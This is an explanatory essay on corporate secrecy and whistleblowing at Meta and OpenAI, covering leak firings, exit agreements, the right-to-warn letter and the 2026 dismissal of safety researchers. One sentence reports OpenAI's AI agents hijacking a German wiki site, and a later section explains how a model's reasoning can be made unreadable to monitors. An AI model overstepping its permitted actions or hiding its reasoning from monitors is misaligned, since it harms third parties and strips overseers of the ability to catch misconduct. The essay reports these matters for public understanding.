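Zuckerberg told staff in January that he would be less transparent, explaining, "We try to be really open and then everything I say leaks." If the employer's argument is right, firing leakers should let executives speak freely again. But Meta had changed the meeting format before it announced any firings, and Arnold's statement in February did not mention changing it back.

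This habit predated the 2025 crackdown. According to *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021), a Meta researcher prepared a talk in autumn 2021 on how to cope with working for a company that constantly gets bad press. The company had approved it for an internal research summit, but shortly before the event its legal and communications staff decided the contents were too likely to leak, and the talk was dropped. Employees lost a chance to discuss a problem that many of them presumably shared.

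Firings alone would probably not restore openness to meetings as large as Meta's. Suppose each of 70,000 employees has a one-in-10,000 chance of passing on what Zuckerberg says, independently of the others. On average, seven people would leak each meeting, and fewer than one meeting in a thousand would stay private. If the firings then made everyone ten times less likely to leak, about half of the meetings would still leak, so a sensible chief executive would go on speaking as if reporters were listening.

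If only 500 people know about an unannounced product, the same tenfold drop cuts the chance of a leak from about 5 percent to about half a percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how firings could do much more to protect a launch than to make people franker at a company-wide meeting. Telling fewer people also helps. If only 50 know, the chance of a leak is about half a percent even without the firings.

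It is also uncertain how much the firings frightened employees. The twenty people fired were fewer than one in 3,500 of Meta's staff, but nobody knows how many employees had leaked, so a leaker's chance of being caught can't be estimated from that figure. Some remaining employees expected to be laid off anyway and so had less reason to fear being fired, though they might still have worried about losing severance pay or about damage to their reputation.

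The technology blogger Gruber (2025) doubts that fear is the right way to prevent leaks. He argues that employees at most companies keep quiet because they believe in the mission and want their team to succeed, an attitude he had never sensed at Meta. Its absence would explain why people leaked meetings about layoffs and politics when they had nothing obvious to gain. But loyalty cannot fully explain silence, since even if tens of thousands of employees are loyal, a single resentful one can leak a recording. An employer could accept Gruber's view of why most people keep quiet and still want to fire those who leak.

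Material from inside Meta continued to reach reporters after the firings. In June 2025, four months later, Fortune obtained the memo in which Zuckerberg announced the new AI organization (Goldman 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). In August 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* drew on internal documents. The firings may have reduced leaks, but Zuckerberg had complained that everything he said leaked, and he had little reason to become more open while his memos still reached the press.

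## The critics' case: secrecy rules can suppress safety warnings

Critics of these measures, many of them former OpenAI employees, mostly accept that a company may punish someone for leaking a launch date, but they object when the same rule covers evidence of danger. Policies like Meta's, which disregard motive, treat a warning that a model is unsafe the same as gossip about a headset. Critics argue that this is harmful because outsiders usually can't find the danger themselves.

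### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders can try a model once it is on sale, but they can't see which safeguards failed internal tests or how long managers allowed for testing. In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and other current and former AI company employees (2024) wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with the public. They didn't trust all companies to share it voluntarily, because of "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They argued that until governments supervised the companies properly, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account.

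OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a good example. Users could judge the model's answers, but they learned that the safety team had reportedly rushed its tests to meet the company's own launch date only because employees talked to The Washington Post. US Senator Chuck Grassley cited the story in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, including employees' remarks that the company had "squeezed" its safety procedures (Grassley, 2024).

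Outsiders sometimes find a problem without an insider's help, but they find it late. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI knew for months that its AI agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed it only after independent researchers had done so. The company has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing incidents.

Outside scrutiny had increased by autumn 2026. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general sent the company an investigative subpoena, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. This weakens the critics' premise somewhat, but outside investigators still have to know what to ask for, and employees can often tell them.

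### OpenAI's exit agreements

The critics' best documentary evidence is the paperwork that OpenAI gave departing staff. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed on 17 May 2024 that the exit agreement forbade them ever to criticize the company or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, a stake they had already earned that was often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign because he and his wife had decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the money.

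A non-disparagement clause, which bans criticism, goes further than a confidentiality clause. Confidentiality stops a former employee from revealing an unpublished test result, while non-disparagement also stops them from calling the company reckless because of something they read in a newspaper. Banning such criticism doesn't protect training methods from spies or products from rivals, so the arguments for secrecy in the security case and the employer's case barely apply. Companies sometimes pay departing staff to promise not to criticize them, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned.

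OpenAI first replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. The next day Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about canceling equity, and said he had not known about it. Days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents showed he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. The executives had at least approved the system, even if Altman had not read every clause he signed. In two cases Vox reviewed, the former employee had only seven days to accept the long and complex termination papers.

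On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit paperwork. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from that paperwork and to release people from existing bans, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress the company had caused.

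The extent of the release was unclear for a while. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email lifting the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement. He asked for permission to mention it and got it, as thezvi recounts. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release, so outsiders could not tell whose silence was voluntary. Piper later wrote that she was confident OpenAI had retracted the agreement widely. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all later told her that it covered them.

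OpenAI still controlled when its shareholders could sell. CNBC found that in at least two sales it had let current employees sell up to $10 million of equity and former employees only $2 million. After the uproar, the company said it would offer everyone the same terms and did not expect to change that policy. One former employee wrote to ask whether it would ever exclude people from a sale, since equity is worth little to an owner who isn't allowed to sell it.

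### The right to warn

The open letter followed on 4 June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away vested pay.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
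3. They would let staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, so long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The signers agreed that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns existed, should use it first. Until then, they wanted to remain free to raise them publicly.

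OpenAI had conceded most of the first demand two weeks earlier. The fourth demand is the contentious one, and no large AI company appears to have adopted it. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied that disclosing a lab's confidential information, however good the intentions, "can be outright dangerous", and that the letter would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged fit. His objection is serious because a researcher who publishes proof that a safeguard is weak may teach attackers how to get past it. Even a researcher who understands the flaw well may misjudge who will exploit it.

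Achiam also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff might later talk about what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing that she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But Askell was describing objections made inside the company, and her colleagues might have felt differently if they had expected her to take them to a newspaper.

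The companies also say that staff can already raise concerns internally. OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Askell mentioned a similar hotline at Anthropic for breaches of its safety policy. Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, answered that employees who find their company breaking its own safety commitments can turn only to that company. Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed.

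Two other signers, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, said the letter aimed to get companies to build a channel that people would actually use. The threat of publication gives companies a reason to build one. This reverses Andrew Bosworth's argument at Meta, since here employees are trying to teach executives what to expect next time.

The letter does not specify who decides that a process has failed. Suppose a researcher reports a risk, and managers study the report but release the model anyway. The managers would say the process worked and the researcher lost the argument, while the researcher might see a failure that justifies going public. An independent body with the power to decide would help, so the second principle matters a great deal to the fourth. thezvi, who is generally sympathetic to the signers, supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. In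 thezvi's view, someone who sees a grave enough danger should break the rule and accept the consequences, though companies should at least not sue them.

Two years later, the law still offered little help to anyone who went to a private organization. Nolan reported in October 2026 that Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety groups. Bullock also thought there probably shouldn't be one.

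### The complaint to the securities regulator

In July 2024 a complaint against OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became public. One or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed it, and their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, had followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's law firm, lists four alleged violations. OpenAI's agreements:

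- banned criticism without making an exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- required employees to keep secret the agreements that contained these terms;
- made employees give up the payments that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

The consent requirement may be the most troubling, since an employee who wanted to report OpenAI to the government would first have had to tell OpenAI. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement and fine the company for each improper agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to be made to tell past and current staff about the violations and their right to report, and to correct its "culture of secrecy". In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) added that the complaint sought an investigation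 of any misconduct that employees had been too intimidated to disclose.

The SEC had a precedent for a penalty. In 2015 it sanctioned KBR, an engineering company, over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that the SEC would not confirm receiving a complaint about OpenAI, and that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the SEC was investigating.

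The complaint asked for much less than the open letter did. OpenAI could have met most of the complaint's demands by letting staff speak to federal authorities without asking permission, while still forbidding them to give confidential information to reporters. That would help people who want to warn a regulator, and it would not expose secrets to the public.

Grassley pressed Altman on the same point in August, asking whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employee requests to disclose information to federal authorities it had received since 2023, and whether it had allowed them. The number might be hard to interpret, because a count of zero could mean either that employees had nothing to report or that they were afraid to ask.

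### Whom companies choose to pursue

Critics also accuse companies of enforcing secrecy selectively. An engineer may be fired for giving a reporter the same facts about an unreleased project that an executive can give that reporter with the company's approval. Companies do give some journalists access, as Meta did when Alex Heath visited TBD Lab.

A company would answer that authorization is what separates a legitimate disclosure from a leak. It owns the information, and its executives can weigh what rivals would learn before they release any of it. That seems right for product plans. But the people who authorize the release of safety findings are often the ones a bad result would embarrass. If they approve reassuring results and withhold alarming ones, the public gets a distorted picture even though everyone has followed the rules.

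To prove that a company punished someone unfairly, critics would need two disclosures with similar contents and risks, one that the company approved or ignored and one that it fired someone for. No such pair has become public. Meta has not said what the employees it fired in 2025 disclosed, and OpenAI has not given its specific reasons for the 2026 dismissals, so outsiders have little to compare.

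The available evidence comes from people who have fallen out with a company or depend on its cooperation. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded METR, listed informal ways AI companies can make life harder for critics, including being "stricter about enforcing confidentiality policies with you". She was describing her general experience and gave no example. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him over disclosures that were normal there, and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed it.

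A broad rule would make selective enforcement easy and hard to detect. Suppose employees accidentally break the confidentiality policy four times a year on average, perhaps by mentioning a deadline to a friend. If the lapses happen at random, a search of one person's messages from a given year will find at least one about 98 percent of the time. The company could then truthfully say that it fired the person for breaking the policy. But investigators would have found a breach by almost anyone, so the breach does not explain why they searched that person's messages.

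OpenAI rejects this account of the 2026 dismissals. It said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), and told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI could support its account by letting an outside evaluator confidentially compare the three cases with similar breaches for which it fired nobody.

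### Why people say less than the rules allow

Unclear limits can silence people who have broken no rule. Suppose an employee with $2 million of unsold equity wants to criticize a safety decision in public and is 95 percent sure that the policy allows it. If a mistake would mean losing all the equity, speaking carries an expected loss of $100,000, while staying quiet costs the employee nothing. Since most of the benefit of speaking goes to other people, many sensible people in that position would stay quiet even though the company has not forbidden the remark.

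A company can therefore deter speech with a threat it never carries out. OpenAI's statement that it had never canceled anyone's equity is a weaker defense than it sounds, because people who feared losing their equity would have kept quiet, leaving the company no reason to cancel it.

Money may not be the main deterrent, however. Barnes, who had signed the exit agreement, said that as far as she could recall, the risk of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. In her experience, confidentiality agreements and the companies' informal power did more to discourage criticism. OpenAI's reversal in May 2024 left both in place.

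This fear may be why all four current OpenAI employees who signed the open letter did so anonymously. The only current employee of any AI company who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing in particular to warn about.

The signers gave the press few specifics. Kokotajlo's only specific claim in The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges had so little substance, though the signers may also have had nothing worse to report.

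Former employees have since become more outspoken. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, and was due to testify to the New York City Council on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). On 8 October, the researchers OpenAI had just dismissed published a four-page letter under their own names. OpenAI's old exit agreement would have forbidden anyone who signed it to publish such criticism.

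People who still work at the companies have more to lose. Jasmine Wang, one of the three, wrote that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", Forlini reported. OpenAI may have good reasons not to disclose the details of a dismissal, including the former employee's privacy. But colleagues who don't know which conversations got someone fired have to guess which of their own are safe, and cautious ones will probably avoid some that the company would have allowed.

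## Why OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024

In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The reporters, Erin Woo and Stephanie Palazzolo, relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the situation and wrote that it was not clear what the researchers had leaked. Aschenbrenner has since described his dismissal in detail, and OpenAI has disputed parts of his account. Very little has become public about Izmailov's dismissal.

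### The first report and the guesses that followed

Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says Izmailov worked on reasoning and had earlier spent time on the same team. It also cites a report by The Information that the firings followed an internal investigation.

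Woo and Palazzolo describe the firings in the context of OpenAI's recent leadership dispute. The board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned within days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, took part in the attempt to oust him, and Aschenbrenner was Sutskever's ally. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a board-led investigation cleared him, and the two firings were among the first staffing changes to become public after that. The timing suggests a link between the dispute and the firings, but it doesn't show that the dispute caused them.

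The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* suggested that the two might have leaked news of Q*, an OpenAI project on reasoning, because it was the only major recent leak and their jobs seemed to fit, though many other employees' jobs would have fitted too. Gizmodo went further and wrote that OpenAI had fired both men for leaking to journalists, crediting The Information for the claim about Aschenbrenner.

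No public evidence shows that either man gave anything to a journalist, though people still repeat that claim. Woo and Palazzolo reported an allegation of leaking. The only recipients anyone has since described are three outside researchers to whom Aschenbrenner sent a document.

### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner gave his side in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner* in June 2024. Patel introduced him as a friend. Aschenbrenner was also starting an investment firm and releasing a series of essays that warned of Chinese espionage at AI companies, so he had an interest in being seen as someone OpenAI had punished for raising the same danger. But he admitted that he had "ruffled some feathers" and had not always been diplomatic.

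By his account, the trouble began in 2023, when he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy that he had done so, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. HR gave him an official warning. He says the HR representative told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

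In the spring of 2024 the company called him in to talk with a lawyer, and the conversation soon became hostile. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and on how well a company should guard artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks. The lawyer also asked about government involvement in AGI, whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was removing Altman. OpenAI fired him after investigators had also spoken to a couple of his colleagues and gone through all his digital records from his time at the company.

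The main charge was that he had leaked a document, but he says the company added others:

- He had been unforthcoming, because he did not at first remember who had received the document.
- He had engaged on policy in ways the company disliked, for instance by telling outside researchers, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project. Investigators also cited a private message to a friendly colleague from five or six months earlier.
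- He already had the warning over the memo. He says OpenAI told him that this was why it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

When OpenAI fired him, he was close to vesting his first equity, worth nearly a million dollars. OpenAI still offered him the equity if he signed its exit agreement, and he refused. The offer makes it unlikely that OpenAI fired him mainly to save the money, though the company might have wanted his signature.

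### The document and the disputed line

The document was a set of ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. Aschenbrenner says he spent a day writing it and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. Before sending it, he removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The copy he sent still linked to internal slides, but the recipients could not open them.

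He says that when he pressed OpenAI to identify the confidential part, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He answered that the dates were not secret. A couple of months before he wrote the document, OpenAI had announced the superalignment team with a four-year planning horizon, which ran from 2023 to 2027. He added that Altman said this sort of thing in public all the time.

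His answer is convincing about the dates. A rival who already knew that OpenAI had given a safety team four years to solve a problem would have learned little from the document, although OpenAI could object that this isn't the same as planning for AGI by then. His answer doesn't cover the second half of the line. If "not setting timelines for preparedness" described a decision inside OpenAI, it was probably non-public, and it would have embarrassed OpenAI more than it helped a competitor. If the phrase was his own criticism or suggestion, he revealed less. Outsiders can't tell which it was without the document.

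Sharing non-public information is not a leak if the company permits it. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI staff sent safety ideas to outside researchers for feedback "all the time", which, if true, comes close to permission. He told a few dozen former colleagues about the charges and says they all found them insane, but they were reacting to his version of events, and we have only his word for what they said. An employer could also object that he decided for himself which passages to remove, when someone else at OpenAI might have removed more.

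Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, interviewed former colleagues of Aschenbrenner, who were divided about him. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson admired how readily he took responsibility for a stalled project. A researcher still at OpenAI had found his willingness to annoy senior people alarming. Two people told Goldman they had heard Aschenbrenner at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many graphics processors OpenAI had. Aschenbrenner and Wang both denied it. According to Goldman, the alleged remark had nothing to do with the firing, although people sometimes cite it as a reason.

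### OpenAI's reply

Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported the interview in June, and OpenAI did not respond. The headline simplifies his account. He said OpenAI gave the document as the main reason for firing him, and that his earlier warning made the penalty worse.

OpenAI responded in July, when The New York Times revealed the 2023 intrusion into the company's messaging system. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the company valued the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that raising them "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its work. In the published remarks, she did not mention the document, the HR warning or the questions about loyalty.

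Bourgeois's denial and Aschenbrenner's account could both be true in a narrow sense, although they seem to contradict each other directly. OpenAI may mean that it didn't fire him for believing its security was weak. It could still have counted against him the warning he received for taking his concerns to the board. If OpenAI meant to deny that too, it could have said that the warning played no part.

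It is also unclear which security incident Aschenbrenner meant. The Times took it to be the early-2023 intrusion. Bourgeois replied, in a statement quoted by CryptoSlate, that OpenAI had dealt with that intrusion and told the board about it "before he joined the company". But Aschenbrenner told Patel that the incident came a few weeks after he had written his memo, when he was already working there. According to a correction at the end of Patel's transcript, an item previously linked at this point was not the incident he meant. He was probably talking about a different incident, which nobody has publicly identified, in which case OpenAI corrected him on a point he had not made. He may instead have got the order of events wrong.

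OpenAI has not given its own version of the HR conversation either. If HR did call his worry racist, the reason may have been partly legal. The Star notes that federal and California law forbid the company to exclude people because of their nationality. HR may also have feared that a memo about Chinese spies would lead to suspicion of Chinese colleagues. These concerns would be a reason to handle the subject carefully, but a poor reason to object to the board reading about it.

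### Izmailov

Little is publicly known about Izmailov's case. He worked on reasoning and had once worked on safety. One unnamed person told The Information that OpenAI had fired him over an alleged leak. He does not appear to have given a public account, and Aschenbrenner did not mention him when he described his own dismissal to Patel.

Aschenbrenner's story is not evidence of why OpenAI fired Izmailov. Nothing public suggests that Izmailov wrote a security memo, went to the board or sent a document to outside researchers. He may have leaked something serious or nothing at all, and OpenAI may have investigated the two men together or finished two separate investigations at about the same time.

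### Three explanations

OpenAI may have fired Aschenbrenner because he had breached confidentiality, because he had gone to the board, or because he was on the losing side of the November 2023 conflict. The table compares these explanations with what is known or claimed.

| Fact or claim | Real breach | Punishment for going to the board | Factional conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner admits sending the document to outsiders | Fits, if he lacked permission | Fits if the document was a pretext or counted as a second offense | Fits if it was a pretext |
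| He says colleagues often shared such material | Counts against it, unless this document was unusually sensitive | Fits | Fits |
| He says investigators found the document while searching his records | Doesn't explain why they searched | Fits | Fits |
| He says the earlier warning turned a second warning into a firing; OpenAI denies that his concerns led to it | Possible, since employers often punish a second offense more harshly | Strong support, if true | Neutral |
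| He says he won a promotion a few months before the firing | Fits, since nobody had yet found the document | Counts against it, if the promotion came after the warning | Fits, if his standing fell once his allies lost influence |
| He says a lawyer asked about loyalty and the board crisis | Hard to explain | Fits in part | Fits best |
| OpenAI fired Izmailov too | Fits, if he also leaked | No known connection | Weak fit, since he had left the safety team |

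Most of these facts come from Aschenbrenner, so the table favors his side. OpenAI could make the first column much stronger by publishing the document or describing what else it contained.

Aschenbrenner's account, even if accurate, does not show that the document was irrelevant to his firing. He says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning this time if he had not already been warned over the memo. By that account, neither act alone would have been enough to get him fired, and he did keep his job after the memo.

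Whether that was fair depends partly on the order of events, which he did not make clear. A second offense usually deserves a harsher penalty because the employee has already been told to stop. But he wrote the document in about the autumn of 2023, and the month of the HR warning is not public. If he sent the document first, he could hardly have been ignoring the warning. The two acts were also quite different, and an employee told not to bypass managers when writing to the board would not learn from that to stop asking outside researchers for comments.

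Some other evidence supports the idea that executives resented Aschenbrenner's decision to go to the board. Helen Toner, who was on the board that removed Altman, testified in May 2026 that his "resistance of board oversight" had been part of the problem, according to Fortune (2026). A chief executive who disliked oversight would probably also dislike employees who brought complaints to the board. However, Toner was describing Altman's general conduct, and nobody has reported that he personally decided to fire Aschenbrenner. A manager could also object in good faith that the memo skipped several levels of the company. Patel raised this possibility in the interview, though he thought it odd for HR to treat the board as an adversary when the board's job was to check that OpenAI was pursuing its mission.

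The factional conflict was real. At the same trial, Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, said that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized", Fortune (2024) reported that August. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the superalignment team, left in May 2024, and the team soon dissolved. Fortune (2024) listed them in a series of safety departures with Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and another researcher, William Saunders.

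Aschenbrenner had also declined to sign the letter calling for the board to resign, which most employees signed during the crisis. He thought the board had lost too much trust to stay, but he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. He says he signed nothing "despite pressure to do so".

But if OpenAI was purging Altman's opponents, it did so very selectively. Leike was far more senior than Aschenbrenner and had not signed the letter either, yet he wasn't fired and resigned a month after Aschenbrenner's dismissal. Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman, eventually signed. Executives may have hesitated to fire such prominent people because it would have caused much more trouble than firing a junior researcher. Most American employers can also dismiss someone without giving a reason, and Aschenbrenner said it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to tell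 him that they disagreed and should part ways. If managers only wanted him gone, they didn't need to accuse him of leaking, although an accusation would be easier to defend to his colleagues than a political dismissal.

OpenAI most likely fired Aschenbrenner for a combination of reasons. It could cite a rule against sharing the document, and the earlier HR warning made a second lapse look worse. Mistrust left over from November probably made managers less willing to forgive him. If they had trusted him, they would probably have only reminded him to ask first, since the planning document was six months old and the computing plans had been removed. This judgment is based largely on one man's account and can't be applied to Izmailov. A copy of the HR warning, or evidence that OpenAI had fired others for similar sharing, could change it.

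### Fired for a leak after complaining about security

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner for leaking after he had complained that it guarded its secrets poorly. His position was consistent, though some people see hypocrisy in it, because someone can want a company to protect its secrets and still want outside experts to comment on a safety plan. His memo was about model weights and algorithmic secrets. The document he shared outside the company was about safety planning, and by his account he had removed the one detail that might have mattered to a competitor.

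He shared the document through Google Docs from his company email and made no attempt to hide it. If his account is right, OpenAI found out more than six months later, and only by searching all his records. Perhaps such sharing was as ordinary as he says, so nobody had looked. Otherwise, OpenAI had failed to notice an employee openly sending out a document it considered confidential, which is roughly what his memo had warned about.

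## Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026

About two and a half years after firing Aschenbrenner, OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It accused them, as it had accused him, of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers published their account about a week later, and OpenAI replied the next morning. Much of the dispute is about whether the company's rules allowed the researchers' contacts with outside experts.

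### The article about Astra

The trouble began on 1 September, when The Information reported that OpenAI was experimenting with a secret technique in its Astra model that could make the model's reasoning harder to interpret. Many AI models work through a hard problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. *This Is the Worst Possible Time for OpenAI to BfЖ7!م#2猫$9&क* (Wright, 2026; the gibberish is deliberate) compares it to a student showing work on a test. People or other AI models can read the text for signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. Researchers call a model monitorable if such reading reliably catches bad behavior.

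A model that reasons in readable text loses information between steps. It feeds each word it produces back in at the start of its next calculation, and a word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6). The internal state that produced the word might consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits in all. A designer could have the model feed those numbers back in directly to lose less information, but people can't read them. This is one well-known way to trade readability for performance, and Astra's technique may work differently.

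The article dealt with the three researchers' own specialty. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published in October, says that they had started a cross-industry position paper on monitorability before joining the company, and that two of them were its lead authors. It also says that Korbak had worked at OpenAI on finding out why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models. This confirmed the drop, although the letter described the article's subject as "supposed" new architectures.

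An inquiry into who had talked to The Information would naturally start with safety researchers like Korbak, even if no manager held their views against them. Safety researchers tend to know the most about a safety problem, and their colleagues know that they worry about it.

### The phones and the Signal chats

In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It then asked to see their chats on Signal, the encrypted messaging app, according to Free Press Journal's account of a Wall Street Journal report of 22 October. The team found that some of them had been messaging Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, reportedly using disappearing messages. OpenAI suspected the three of giving him details of its internal model designs.

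Greenblatt is known for his work at Redwood Research, which had examined OpenAI's records with METR after the Hugging Face break-in. Contact with him is less surprising because OpenAI had let Redwood see some confidential material for that work that summer. But permission to discuss the break-in would not have covered the design of a new model.

Investigators asked for the phones because they had no other way to read the chats. A company can search its own Slack and email without asking anyone, but Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. If someone turns on disappearing messages, the app also deletes each message from every phone in the chat after a set time. An investigator who looks at such a phone may learn that two people were in touch but not what they wrote. The missing messages don't prove that anyone shared a secret, and an innocent researcher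 may have lost the best evidence for clearing their name.

People have ordinary reasons to set messages to disappear. Someone who steals or hacks a phone can read the old chats on it, and AI safety researchers think about that risk more than most people do. OpenAI could still reasonably object, because by autumn authorities were looking into the Hugging Face break-in, and a company under investigation generally has to keep relevant records. Staff who discussed the break-in in disappearing messages could have caused OpenAI legal trouble even if they had revealed nothing secret.

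### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its early version described three unnamed researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The Journal later added the names, citing anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). TechCrunch, Quartz, Fox Business and Decrypt all based their stories on the Journal's, so they don't independently corroborate the allegation.

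Sources differ slightly on when OpenAI fired the three. Free Press Journal gives 1 October, but it wrongly places the dismissals after the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder, who was arrested at least eight days after them. The researchers wrote in their letter that OpenAI had fired them "last week", and the company used the same words on Friday 9 October, which points to the week beginning Monday 28 September. The Journal had the story on Thursday 1 October, so the dismissals happened between that Monday and that Thursday, possibly on the Thursday. OpenAI's staff found the recorder at about the same time, on 30 September, but nothing public connects the two matters.

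Korbak says he was summoned to a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who told him that the company no longer trusted him. Forlini reported that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason for firing him only verbally.

OpenAI told the Journal that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" and had acted "outside established company procedures". "Accessing" probably refers to Wang, whose case concerns an executive's email, while the rest fits Korbak and Balesni better. The Journal's first story was about information shared with a safety organization, so it may not have described all three cases.

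### The letter and OpenAI's answer

Korbak and colleagues addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety at the company. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that make advanced models harder to monitor, and to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also asked for clear instructions on how employees may work with outside safety organizations.

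The three also responded to some rumors, including one that somebody had shared a board-level memo. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them and that they believed the rumor rested on a mistaken assumption. They also denied telling the media about their own dismissals. They did not mention Signal or Greenblatt, both of whom became part of the public story two weeks later.

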